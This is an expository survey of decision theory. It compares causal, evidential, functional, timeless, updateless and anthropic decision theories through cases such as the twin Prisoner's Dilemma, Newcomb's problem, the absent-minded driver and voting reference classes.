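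A game that his friend Bob Wolf invented shows how fragile this reliance can be. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. The dominance argument doesn't apply, because refraining is better if all the others refrain. Even a causal decision theorist will refrain if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will. But if the others choose independently and are equally likely to refrain, each must be more than about 89% likely to refrain for that chance to exceed 10%.

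Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation, while Wolf would push even if the other players were all logicians. Hofstadter worried about "reverberant doubt". A player who feels slightly tempted to push realises that the others probably feel the same, which makes refraining more dangerous and increases the temptation. Treating oneself as typical can therefore undermine cooperation as well as support it.

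### When the best common answer is to randomise

In some symmetric problems, everyone does badly if they all choose the same act. Hofstadter imagined a trillionaire who writes to twenty people, offering a billion dollars to whoever sends in their name, provided that nobody else does. They cannot communicate or share the prize. If they all send their names or all stay silent, nobody wins.

Superrational players can still follow the same policy if each rolls a twenty-sided die and sends her name only if one particular side comes up. The probability that exactly one person sends a name is 20 × (1/20) × (19/20)<sup>19</sup>, or about 38%, so each player has a nearly 2% chance of winning. Any other shared probability of sending a name gives each player a lower chance. One objection is that a player with a losing roll has nothing to lose by sending her name anyway. Hofstadter replied that if she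 would do that, she never really decided to abide by the die. He could have added that the others with losing rolls have the same excuse, and that if they all use it nobody wins.

Hofstadter then ran a real lottery for readers of his column. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and a reader could claim any number of entries on one postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 readers had thought seriously about the problem. Their best common policy was for each to roll a die with about 6,667 sides and send in a single entry only if one chosen side came up. There would be a 22% chance that nobody entered, but the expected prize would be nearly $520,000. He received more than 2,000 postcards. Among the senders, 1,133 claimed a single entry, but 33 claimed a million and 14 claimed a googolplex (1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros). Others defined even larger numbers, so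 the prize was effectively zero.

Randomising does not help in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If Aomame and her twin each independently cooperate with probability *x*, each can expect 1 + 8*x* − 4*x*² dollars, which is highest when *x* is 1. But if a lone defector got $12 instead of $10, the best common policy would be to cooperate with probability 5/6, for an expected $5.17 each. Asking what everyone should do therefore does not always favour cooperating with certainty.

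### Whether one player can choose for both

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the fallacy of the twins because, he says, it confuses "we will choose alike" with "I can choose for both". Rational players choose alike because each independently finds the rational choice. To find that choice, Aomame has to consider what would happen if she made either one, including the irrational one. A rational twin would not necessarily make the same mistake. If one person controlled both choices, cooperating would be best, but that would be a different, one-player game.

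Hofstadter had already answered a similar complaint, that his argument relied on voodoo. He compared the players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13. Each can be sure that the other will get the same answer, though neither influences the other. If one child writes 49, then checks her work and changes it to 39, she will also change her mind about what the other child wrote, without imagining that the other child's answer has changed. Likewise, a player who is persuaded to cooperate should expect that the others have been persuaded too, even if their answers are already in sealed envelopes on her desk. Hofstadter admitted that talk of "choosing" for everyone was misleading, because the players are working out an answer.

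The comparison explains how choices can match without influence, but it doesn't establish that cooperating is the right answer. Hofstadter's players decide by asking which common answer pays best. The children don't get 39 that way, and the answer would still be 39 if they would all receive $57 for writing 49. Payoffs are relevant to a rational choice and not to arithmetic, but CDT also takes them into account. The two sides disagree about which payoffs to compare, and the uniformity of reason does not settle that.

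Others defend cooperation by appealing to exact copies. Oesterheld points out that deterministic copies in identical circumstances cannot choose differently. One player therefore cannot get $10 while the other gets nothing, and an agent who defects in the hope of $10 is mistaken about her situation. But if the past has already ensured that both copies will defect, mutual cooperation is impossible too, yet Aomame has to treat it as available in order to deliberate at all.

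The disagreement is therefore about what to hold fixed when Aomame supposes that she acts differently. Under CDT, she holds the twin's choice fixed and supposes that the match fails. Terence Horgan, whose 1981 discussion of the argument preceded Hofstadter's, favoured a "backtracking" reading, on which she holds the match fixed and supposes that whatever led up to both choices was different. If both players in fact defect, Horgan's reading implies that the twin would have cooperated had Aomame done so, while the causal reading implies that the twin would still have defected. An advantage of Horgan's reading is that Aomame compares the outcomes she actually expects. Critics reply that she is then comparing situations she has no power to bring about.

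Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, argues that cooperation is attractive because the players together have a causal power over the outcome that neither has alone, rather than because of the evidence that each choice provides. People may be drawn to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because they naturally but unjustifiably assume that they share such a power with the predictor. This explanation gives a reason for thinking as a group, but it does not support everything that EDT recommends.

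Howard avoided disputes about free will and backwards causation by replacing the players with computer programs that can read each other's code. His program MIRROR cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another. Each copy of MIRROR scores 13 and each defector scores 9.

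Howard thought that this vindicated the symmetry argument under certain assumptions. But unlike the programs, Aomame's twin cannot observe her and respond. If a programmer alters one copy of MIRROR so that it defects, the other copies detect the change and defect against it. A causal decision theorist choosing which program to enter can therefore have an ordinary causal reason to enter MIRROR.

### Lewis on the dilemma as a Newcomb problem

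Steven Brams argued in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975) that the prisoners' dilemma has the payoff structure of a symmetrical Newcomb's problem. Lewis went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) and claimed that the two are the same problem. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000 alone. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

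Lewis holds that it does not matter whether anyone makes a prediction, or whether it comes before the choice. It is enough that some process the agent cannot affect could be used to predict her choice. One such process is to put a replica of her in the same predicament and see what it does. A replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, but the most readily available kind is another person, such as a fellow prisoner.

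EDT can recommend leaving the $1,000 even if the replica is a poor one. It does so if the probability of a match if the agent takes the $1,000 and the probability of a match if she leaves it average more than (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, this threshold is 0.5005. Aomame's threshold is much higher because she may lose as much by cooperating as she could gain from her twin's cooperation, whereas Lewis's prisoner gives up $1,000 for a better chance of a million.

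If Lewis is right, an evidential decision theorist who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar prisoner. Lewis himself would take both boxes. He would also defect, even if he were certain that the other prisoner would match him, because his choice would not affect the other's and he would be better off defecting whatever the other did. So, unlike Binmore, he did not need to deny that the other prisoner would have made the same mistake.

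Leslie (1991) complains that Lewis was not persuaded by his own points. In Leslie's example, someone with a true double in the other half of the universe can ensure that a bird is killed there by throwing a stone in her own half, because her double will throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's act, and considers it just as good as real causation for guaranteeing that things get done. Lewis would not accept that it is just as good for choosing between acts, so the example illustrates the disagreement but does not resolve it.

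Philosophers also dispute whether the prisoners' dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintains that only some prisoners' dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems, and Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies that the two are the same. Lewis hoped to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to matter by pointing out that prisoners' dilemmas are common. But he acknowledged that if the players are too dissimilar, or the stakes require too much similarity, every theory recommends defecting. So CDT and EDT disagree about everyday dilemmas only when people's choices are good enough evidence about one another.

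### Already knowing the other's choice

In Hofstadter's example of the sealed envelopes, the other players have already chosen, but Aomame's choice can still be evidence about what they chose. If she opens the envelopes and learns for certain that her twin has cooperated, her own choice is no longer evidence about the twin's. Under EDT, she then compares $10 for defecting with $5 for cooperating. If she learns that the twin has defected, she compares $1 for defecting with nothing for cooperating. In both cases EDT now recommends defecting, as CDT does.

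EDT may still favour cooperating after an unreliable report of the twin's choice. Suppose Aomame initially thinks a match is 90% likely, then hears that her twin has cooperated, and that the report's accuracy does not depend on what she does. If such reports are right 80% of the time, cooperating is worth about $4.86 and defecting about $3.77, so EDT favours cooperating. If they are right 90% of the time, cooperating is worth about $4.94 and defecting $5.50, so EDT favours defecting.

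Oesterheld describes a similar case with twenty players. Each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. They get $38 each if they all cooperate and $5 each if they all defect. A player is on the way to post a card marked C when a postal worker, who has become very good at predicting these games, reveals that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player would now get $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. Defecting would also bring more if the player learned that all the others would cooperate, $43 rather than $38.

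The postal worker has been telling every player the same sort of thing, which helps to explain why nearly all of them defect. Each player benefits individually from the information, but they would do better as a group if none of them had it. The postal worker could not truthfully have told them all that everyone else would cooperate, because they would all have responded by defecting.

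## How policy-level decision theories compute a choice

To act on the argument from similarity, Aomame has to work out what else would be different if she chose differently. Under CDT, she treats as different only what her act causes, and under EDT, everything her act is evidence about. Under functional decision theory and its relatives, she treats as different whatever depends on the output of her decision procedure, wherever something runs or models that procedure, and holds everything else fixed.

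### The calculation step by step

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows FDT reasons like this:

1. She treats her decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and situation as input and yields an act. She notes where else something computes or models that function. Here the predictor has a model of it.
2. She supposes that the function yields one-boxing.
3. She works out what would then differ. She would take one box, and the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, would probably have filled it.
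4. She calculates the expected utility, which is $990,000.
5. She repeats the exercise for two-boxing, gets $11,000, and takes one box.

EDT gives the same figures, but the supposition behind them is different. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* expresses it in this formula:

EU<sub>FDT</sub>(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> Pr(MyAlg(input) = *a* □→ *s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

MyAlg is the agent's algorithm, and the input describes the problem, including what she believes and cares about. The formula differs from CDT's only to the left of the arrow, where the agent supposes "if my algorithm were to yield *a* on this input" instead of "if I were to do *a*". When Aomame faces an exact twin, she would get $5 if her algorithm yielded "cooperate" and $1 if it yielded "defect", so she cooperates.

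Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule in terms of a graph whose arrows show what depends on what:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *G* the graph, *x* what she has observed and *V* the utility of the outcome. "Argmax" picks the *a* that gives the highest expected value. The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph and leaves the rest unchanged. A causal decision theorist applies "do" to the variable for her physical act, while a functional decision theorist applies it to the variable for her procedure's output.

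The formula refers to itself, because the agent's model must contain a variable for the result of the calculation she is performing. This self-reference is harmless, because she can represent the result without knowing it, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that finishing the calculation does not give an agent a reason to take both boxes, even though she is now nearly certain that she will take only one and so about 99% certain that it is full. To evaluate taking both, she must again suppose that her procedure yields two-boxing, and on that supposition the box is probably empty.

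### Dependence between calculations

A working calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. They count causal dependence as a special case, so if a scribe copies down what the Paris calculator shows, her note also subjunctively depends on its output. But if both calculators happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* uses the narrower term "algorithmic dependence" for links between the outputs of decision procedures.

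An ordinary causal graph leaves these links out. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) illustrates this with an imagined case in which Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, who have had no contact, each build a machine that multiplies 758,439 by 990,452. An observer who doesn't know the product thinks the third digit is equally likely to be odd or even. She then sees an odd third digit on the Chinese machine. If her graph has no arrow between the machines, she still gives the Mayan machine a 50% chance of showing an even third digit, although the correct probability is close to zero.

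To solve the problem, she needs to add a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. Altair calls this a logical node. Adding a common cause in the machines' past isn't enough, because once she knows that both machines are working properly and have the same input, she can learn nothing more from their history, and their outputs are again independent in the graph. An agent can likewise add a logical node for the output of her own decision algorithm, with arrows to her act, her twin's act and any prediction based on a model of her.

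### Vitamins, termites and an economic depression

FDT and EDT disagree in the Vitamins case. EDT favours taking the vitamins, which has an expected utility of 5.4, against 4.6 for declining. Under FDT, the agent asks whether her having the protective gene depends on the output of her decision procedure. It does not, because a gene neither runs nor models that procedure, so she declines the vitamins, as she would under CDT.

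But the gene has to influence people's choices somehow, or there would be no correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares address this difficulty in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. In their model, the lesion determines which of two utility functions the agent has, and therefore which of two procedures she runs, but she cannot tell which. Changing either procedure's output leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged, so she smokes. They concede that the case is contrived because it requires an agent who does not know her own desires. It also misleads an evidential decision theorist living among others like herself, because none of them would smoke and the correlation would disappear. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

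Their blackmail case avoids this weakness. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is proof that she has no termites, so under EDT she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays, even if she knows her own desires perfectly. Under FDT, she recognises that her decision procedure affects when the letter comes but not whether she has termites, so she refuses. If the chance of termites is 1%, a policy of paying costs her $990 more on average than a policy of refusing.

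EDT can also go wrong about voting. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* describes a case in which Stephen is likely to win only if a severe economic depression is already inevitable. Molly's voting would be evidence that his other supporters will vote, that he will win, and therefore that a depression is coming. Under EDT, she should stay at home. An agent who follows FDT still treats her decision as linked to those of similar voters, but not to the depression, which none of their decisions affect.

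### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in blog posts in 2009, and Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in 2010. Both preceded FDT. In all three theories, an agent's choice can vary with other instances of her reasoning, but the theories differ in what the agent chooses and how she uses new information.

Under timeless decision theory, the agent adds a logical node for her algorithm. As Altair describes, she then proceeds as CDT would, cutting the arrows into that node and calculating from the result. Philosophers usually understand the theory to let her update her probabilities on what she has observed before she does this.

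Under FDT, an agent's observation determines which variable she sets but doesn't change her probabilities. If she observes *x*, she sets her procedure's output for *x*.

Under updateless decision theory, she chooses a whole policy. (Dai's first version had her choose one output at a time, and he later revised it.) *SUDT*, a blog post that sets out a simplified version, has her choose the policy π with the highest value of

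Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*(*w*) × *u*(*o*(*w*, π))

Here *w* ranges over possible worlds, *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of *w*, and *o*(*w*, π) is the outcome of following π in *w*. The agent then does whatever π prescribes for her situation.

| | What the agent varies | What an observation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless | her algorithm's output in the present situation | the probabilities |
| Functional (formula above) | her procedure's output for the present input | which output she varies |
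| Updateless | a whole policy | which part of the policy she carries out |

The boundary between the last two is not sharp. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which agents choose policies, but use the simpler formula because the difference doesn't affect their examples.

Whether Whiff varies one output or compares whole policies affects her choice when she and Poof get 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 otherwise. Suppose they run the same procedure, but each knows which of them he or she is, so the procedure receives two different inputs. If Whiff varies only the output for "I am Whiff", and gives the output for "I am Poof" an independent 30% chance of being "push", she refrains, as an act utilitarian would. If she compares policies, the four possible assignments are worth 10, 0, 0 and 6, so she pushes. With Regan's other payoffs, where the best result requires exactly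 one of them to push, she can choose a policy that gives them different acts. But two policies do this, and *SUDT* acknowledges that people who cannot communicate may not know which of several equally good policies to follow. Copies that break ties in the same way would avoid this problem.

Another case in *SUDT* shows how updating can lead a group to choose badly. An organiser puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. If it lands heads, the organiser asks all of them to answer "heads" or "tails". If it lands tails, the organiser asks only one person, chosen at random. They all want the same outcome, which they get if every answer given matches the coin. A policy on which everyone says "tails" succeeds 99.9% of the time, and one on which everyone says "heads" succeeds 0.1% of the time. But someone who has just been asked can infer that the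 coin almost certainly landed heads, since otherwise the organiser would probably have asked somebody else. If she updates on this and then supposes that everyone answers as she does, "heads" appears to succeed about 99.9% of the time. If they all reason this way, they nearly always fail.

### The absent-minded driver

A similar conflict can arise for one person alone, as the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed with the case of the absent-minded driver. A driver going home has two motorway exits ahead of him, and the second leads home. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and taking neither is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He therefore has to follow the same rule at both.

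Suppose that he continues with probability *p* at each exit. Before setting out, he values this policy at

*p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, which gives 4/3. Always continuing gives 1 and always leaving gives 0, so he does best by randomising.

When he reaches an exit, he may want to recalculate. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he gives himself a 3/5 chance of being at the first and a 2/5 chance of being at the second. If he is at the first, continuing with probability *p* from now on is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. He now wants to maximise

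3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

and the best *p* is 1/3. He has learned nothing that he didn't expect to learn, yet he abandons his plan. If he follows the new rule at both exits, his journey is worth only 1 on average.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that this recalculation is a mistake, because what he does at one exit cannot determine what he does at the other. He should evaluate his present act alone and hold his conduct at the other exit fixed, while recognising that the same reasoning will apply there. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, he can compare his options as follows:

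- Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so overall it is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.
- Leaving is worth 0 if he is at the first exit and 4 if he is at the second, so overall it is also worth 1.6.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other probability is stable, because he would prefer to leave if he expected to continue more than 2/3 of the time, and prefer to continue if he expected to do so less often.

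Policy evaluation is still useful after the repair. The repair restores the best policy by evaluating single acts, but with other payoffs a bad policy can be stable too. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and never leaving is worth 2. A driver who expects always to leave has no reason to continue at the first exit, because he would then leave at the second and get 0. He therefore gets 1, though never leaving would give him 2. Like Whiff and Poof when neither pushes, he is choosing correctly given what he will do elsewhere. He can rule out the inferior plan by comparing whole policies before he sets out.

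### Anthropic decision theory for identical copies

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the uncertainty about one's position comes from a coin toss. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands. If it lands tails, they also erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to work out what she should do without settling that question. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes one's own existence or position as evidence.)

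Each time she wakes, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she knows that after tails she will make the same choice twice, because she will have no way to tell the two days apart. If all her winnings go to a single cause, buying at price *x* has an expected value of

1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

so she should buy for anything less than 67p. If she instead cares about the average gain of the people who wake, and counts Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's as two people, the value is 1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1/2 − *x*, and her limit is 50p. She behaves like someone who gives heads a probability of 1/3 in one case and 1/2 in the other, but the difference comes from her values.

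Armstrong therefore uses only the probability of the coin toss, the agent's utilities and the fact that identical copies choose alike. Beauty would overcount if she raised her probability of tails to 2/3 because she had woken and also counted two purchases after tails. She would then pay up to 80p, and at a price of 75p she would lose an average of 12.5p per experiment. The people in separate rooms make the same mistake if they update on being asked and then each treat their own choice as deciding a million answers.

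Copies who don't care about one another are harder to handle, because they share no goal that Beauty could act on when she chooses on Sunday. For these cases, Armstrong adds the principle that agents should choose alike in any two problems with the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities. He accepts that a causal decision theorist could object that this builds in evidential reasoning. He replies that selfish agents would all gain if everyone followed the principle, and so would want everyone to follow it. This reply is a universalisability test, and it will not persuade someone who doubts that what she would prescribe for all the agents gives her a reason to act.

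Armstrong extends anthropic decision theory to agents who are not identical by defining a "linking", which is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. He calls a linking self-confirming if it would be true whenever both agents believed it. Suppose Aomame and her twin both believe that they will choose alike. They cooperate, and the belief is true. If they both believe that they will choose differently, each expects $10 for defecting and nothing for cooperating, so they both defect and the belief is false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility on that assumption. But Armstrong notes that CDT can also be seen as relying on a self-confirming assumption, that each player will maximise as though they chose independently. Self-confirmation alone is therefore no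 reason to prefer cooperation to defection, and he presents the theory as a way of securing certain gains rather than as the ideal account of rational choice.

### Supposing that a procedure yields what it does not

All these calculations require the agent to consider outputs that her procedure will not produce. If a deterministic procedure outputs one-boxing on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Supposing that it outputs two-boxing on that input therefore involves a contradiction. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles or logical counterfactuals, and have no agreed account of what would be true under them.

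The usual tools cannot evaluate what would happen if a procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if my procedure yields two-boxing, the box is empty" and "if my procedure yields two-boxing, the box contains a billion dollars" are both true of a one-boxer. The usual definition of conditional probability gives no answer when the condition has a probability of zero. The supposition that a one-boxer's procedure yields two-boxing is also a contradiction, so it holds in no possible world, and the agent cannot look for the nearest world where it does.

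Causal counterfactuals are better defined than arithmetical ones. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) represents a situation by a system of equations, one for each variable, and gives an exact procedure for intervening. In the smoking lesion problem, one replaces the equation that determines whether the agent smokes with the chosen value and recalculates. The lesion keeps its value because smoking does not appear in its equation. It is harder to change one fact of arithmetic and keep the others fixed. If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, would 6288 + 1049 be 3160, or still 7337? Either answer breaks some other rule of addition, and arithmetic gives no basis for choosing which rule to give up.

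Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that adjusts an agent's probabilities to a scenario in which a given logical sentence is true, but they acknowledge that they don't know how to define one. Their formula instead takes the graph of dependencies as an input. Pearl explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Until someone solves it, two functional decision theorists can draw different graphs for the same case and reach opposite verdicts, and the theory gives no way to determine which is right.

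The gap can also make an agent choose badly in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers a choice between $5 and $10. An agent might believe something absurd about the $5, such as that she would have to be blind to take it, but this does no harm if she takes the $10 anyway. An equally absurd belief about the $10 could make her reject it, and she might never discover her mistake because she would never take the $10.

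One reply from defenders of FDT is that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians don't know which one is, and some of them explore the consequences in the hope of finding a contradiction. An agent who knows she follows FDT, by contrast, can often predict her own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect her to be nearly certain that she will one-box, and she must still evaluate two-boxing without following its consequences as far as the contradiction.

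They also suggest that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if her algorithm had a different output, and that people already do this quite well. This reply is somewhat persuasive for exact copies and explicit simulations, where it is fairly clear what should change. It is less helpful when the dispute is about whether a dependence exists at all.

*Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* argues that CDT also relies on impossibilities, because a causal counterfactual requires a small "miracle" that breaks the laws of nature. On this view, the important question is which kind of counterfactual is relevant to decisions. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects FDT merely because its suppositions are impossible, but it does not answer the complaint that CDT has a method for working out what follows from its impossible suppositions, while FDT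 lacks one.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a more general defence. It argues that any agent must imagine doing things it will not do in order to compare its options, so an optimal decision function must have some way of doing this. When imagining these actions, EDT makes large changes to the agent's picture of the world, CDT makes minimal ones, and FDT falls in between. *Embedded Agency* similarly argues that calling counterfactuals subjective does not remove the problem, since intelligent agents do *something* when they decide. Both arguments give reason to expect that some method exists, but neither identifies it.

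Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She can suppose this without contradiction, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine that the predictor expected her actual function to behave like the substitute, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

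### Theories that avoid logical counterfactuals

Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, keeps CDT's notion of dependence but applies it to policies. The agent intervenes on a variable for her policy, and anything that depends on the policy changes with it. She can then use Pearl's exact rules, but she has to say what a policy is and when it exists, which Barnett treats as a separate question. If her policy is a present state of her brain, changing it cannot cause yesterday's prediction to change. If it is an earlier state that the predictor examined, it did causally affect the prediction, but it is less clear that she still controls that state when she chooses.

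Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google, return to an evidential approach in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They describe agents that form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. Such an agent predicts its own acts as well as its observations, and treats each act as evidence about what similar agents will do. It can use ordinary conditional probabilities because it is uncertain about its own behaviour. The agents come to believe that others are similar to them because they give higher initial probabilities to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe of similar agents takes less to describe. An agent of this kind will cooperate with its twin.

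A drawback is that the agent reasons as EDT recommends, and conditional probabilities can mislead someone who rarely performs an act. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck her. An EDT agent therefore expects to lose $900 if she takes the $100, so she takes the $1, and her belief that she almost always does so remains accurate. An agent who follows CDT or FDT ignores this correlation and takes the $100.

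Another approach is to let the environment respond directly to the policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learning agent that scores whole policies by their expected reward in the worst environment it considers possible. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent one-boxes with probability *p*, and a predictor with accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy's expected reward is therefore

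10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*)

Raising *p*, the probability of one-boxing, increases the expected payoff if the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55 and reduces it if α is below 0.55. With an accuracy of 0.8, for example, always one-boxing is worth $8 and always two-boxing is worth $3. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in this experiment and did not have to discover that the prediction depended on its policy. Their program passed the agent's policy to the environment, which used it to generate the prediction. A causal decision theorist who could choose what the predictor reads would pick the same policy, just as she might enter MIRROR in Howard's tournament.

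The updateless formula depends on a similar assumption. It avoids logical counterfactuals by using a function *o*(*w*, π) that gives the outcome of every policy in every possible world, but someone has to supply that function. Whoever specifies the outcome of a two-boxing policy in Newcomb's problem must already have decided whether the prediction changes with the policy. *Embedded Agency* observes that when we imagine putting different agents into the same problem, we have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it, "which is most of the work".

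## Deciding which agents count as relevantly similar

To work out what would happen under each policy, a chooser has to decide whose conduct would change with it. The reference class is the set of agents she treats as relevantly similar to herself. Making this class larger or smaller can reverse a verdict even if her goals and options stay the same.

### Three reference classes for Molly

In the invented figures used earlier, Molly's own vote is worth 0.01 to her and the trip to the polls costs 1. Suppose that each further vote for Stephen helps by the same amount, and that she still ignores other people's inconvenience. If *n* of his supporters, including her, will either all vote or all stay at home, voting is worth

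*n* × 0.01 − 1

If Molly generalises over herself alone, voting is worth −0.99 and she stays at home. If she generalises over the supporters who reason as she does, voting is worth −0.50 with 50 of them, 1 with 200, and 99 with 10,000. She should vote if there are more than 100.

If the test generalises over all citizens, so that 10,000 of Leopold's supporters vote whenever 10,000 of Stephen's do, the extra votes cancel out and Molly loses 1 by voting. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* points out that people who ask "What if everyone did that?" almost never mean literally everyone, and that Molly doesn't mind if Leopold's supporters stay at home. People who do mean every citizen are usually worried that nobody will vote, which would be a disaster whichever candidate they prefer.

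These figures leave out the other voters' trips. If Molly also counts each of those trips as a loss of 1, then 10,000 votes bring a gain of 100 and a loss of 10,000, and no reference class makes voting worthwhile. A larger class then helps only if votes achieve more together than they would separately, as they can when the result depends on passing a threshold.

A causal decision theorist doesn't need a reference class, because she counts only what her own act brings about. An evidential decision theorist has to estimate how likely each supporter is to vote if Molly does, and how likely if Molly doesn't. To do this, the theorist must decide whose behaviour to use as evidence. The estimates may differ depending on whether she looks at people of Molly's age, people who follow politics closely or people who have read the same argument about voting.

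### The similarity parameter

Aomame's twin uses the same decision procedure as she does, but real agents rarely match so exactly. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* therefore adds a parameter, *sim*, to FDT, which determines how the outputs of different procedures vary together. At one extreme, only exact instances of the agent's own procedure vary with it. Molly probably has no exact copy among the voters, so she stays at home, as she would under CDT. At the other extreme, every decision procedure varies with hers, because they all bear some abstract mathematical relation to one another. It is hard to say what a stranger's procedure for choosing lunch would yield if Molly's yielded "vote".

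Most cases fall in between. Suppose Aomame plays against Randolf, who randomly follows FDT with probability *r* and CDT otherwise. He defects if he follows CDT, and we assume he does whatever Aomame's procedure yields if he follows FDT. Cooperating is then worth 5*r* dollars on average and defecting is worth $1, so she should cooperate if *r* is greater than 1/5. This threshold is much lower than the 5/7 she needed when her opponent was equally likely to match either choice, because here she can't win $10 by defecting.

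The parameter is part of a moral theory called generalised act consequentialism, which differs from ordinary act consequentialism only in using FDT to calculate an act's expected consequences. The theory is compatible with any account of which consequences are good.

In one example, Jimmy is deciding whether to buy a can of cola from a company whose mining makes local people ill. The company would stop only if a boycott made the mining unprofitable, and buying one can makes no difference. Under a causal version of act consequentialism, Jimmy buys the drink because he will enjoy it. Under the generalised version, he considers what would happen if everyone with a procedure like his refrained in situations like this. If there are enough of them to have a reasonable chance of stopping the company, he refrains. If *sim* is set narrowly, too few people count as similar, and he should buy the cola.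 Nobody would then have grounds under the theory to be indignant at his purchase, because under it acts can be criticised only for their consequences.

### Fitting the parameter to moral convictions

*Sim* has no fixed value. In ethics, *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* proposes adjusting it until the amount of generalising matches our moral convictions, and counts this freedom as an advantage. This lets Molly generalise over exactly the people she wants to include.

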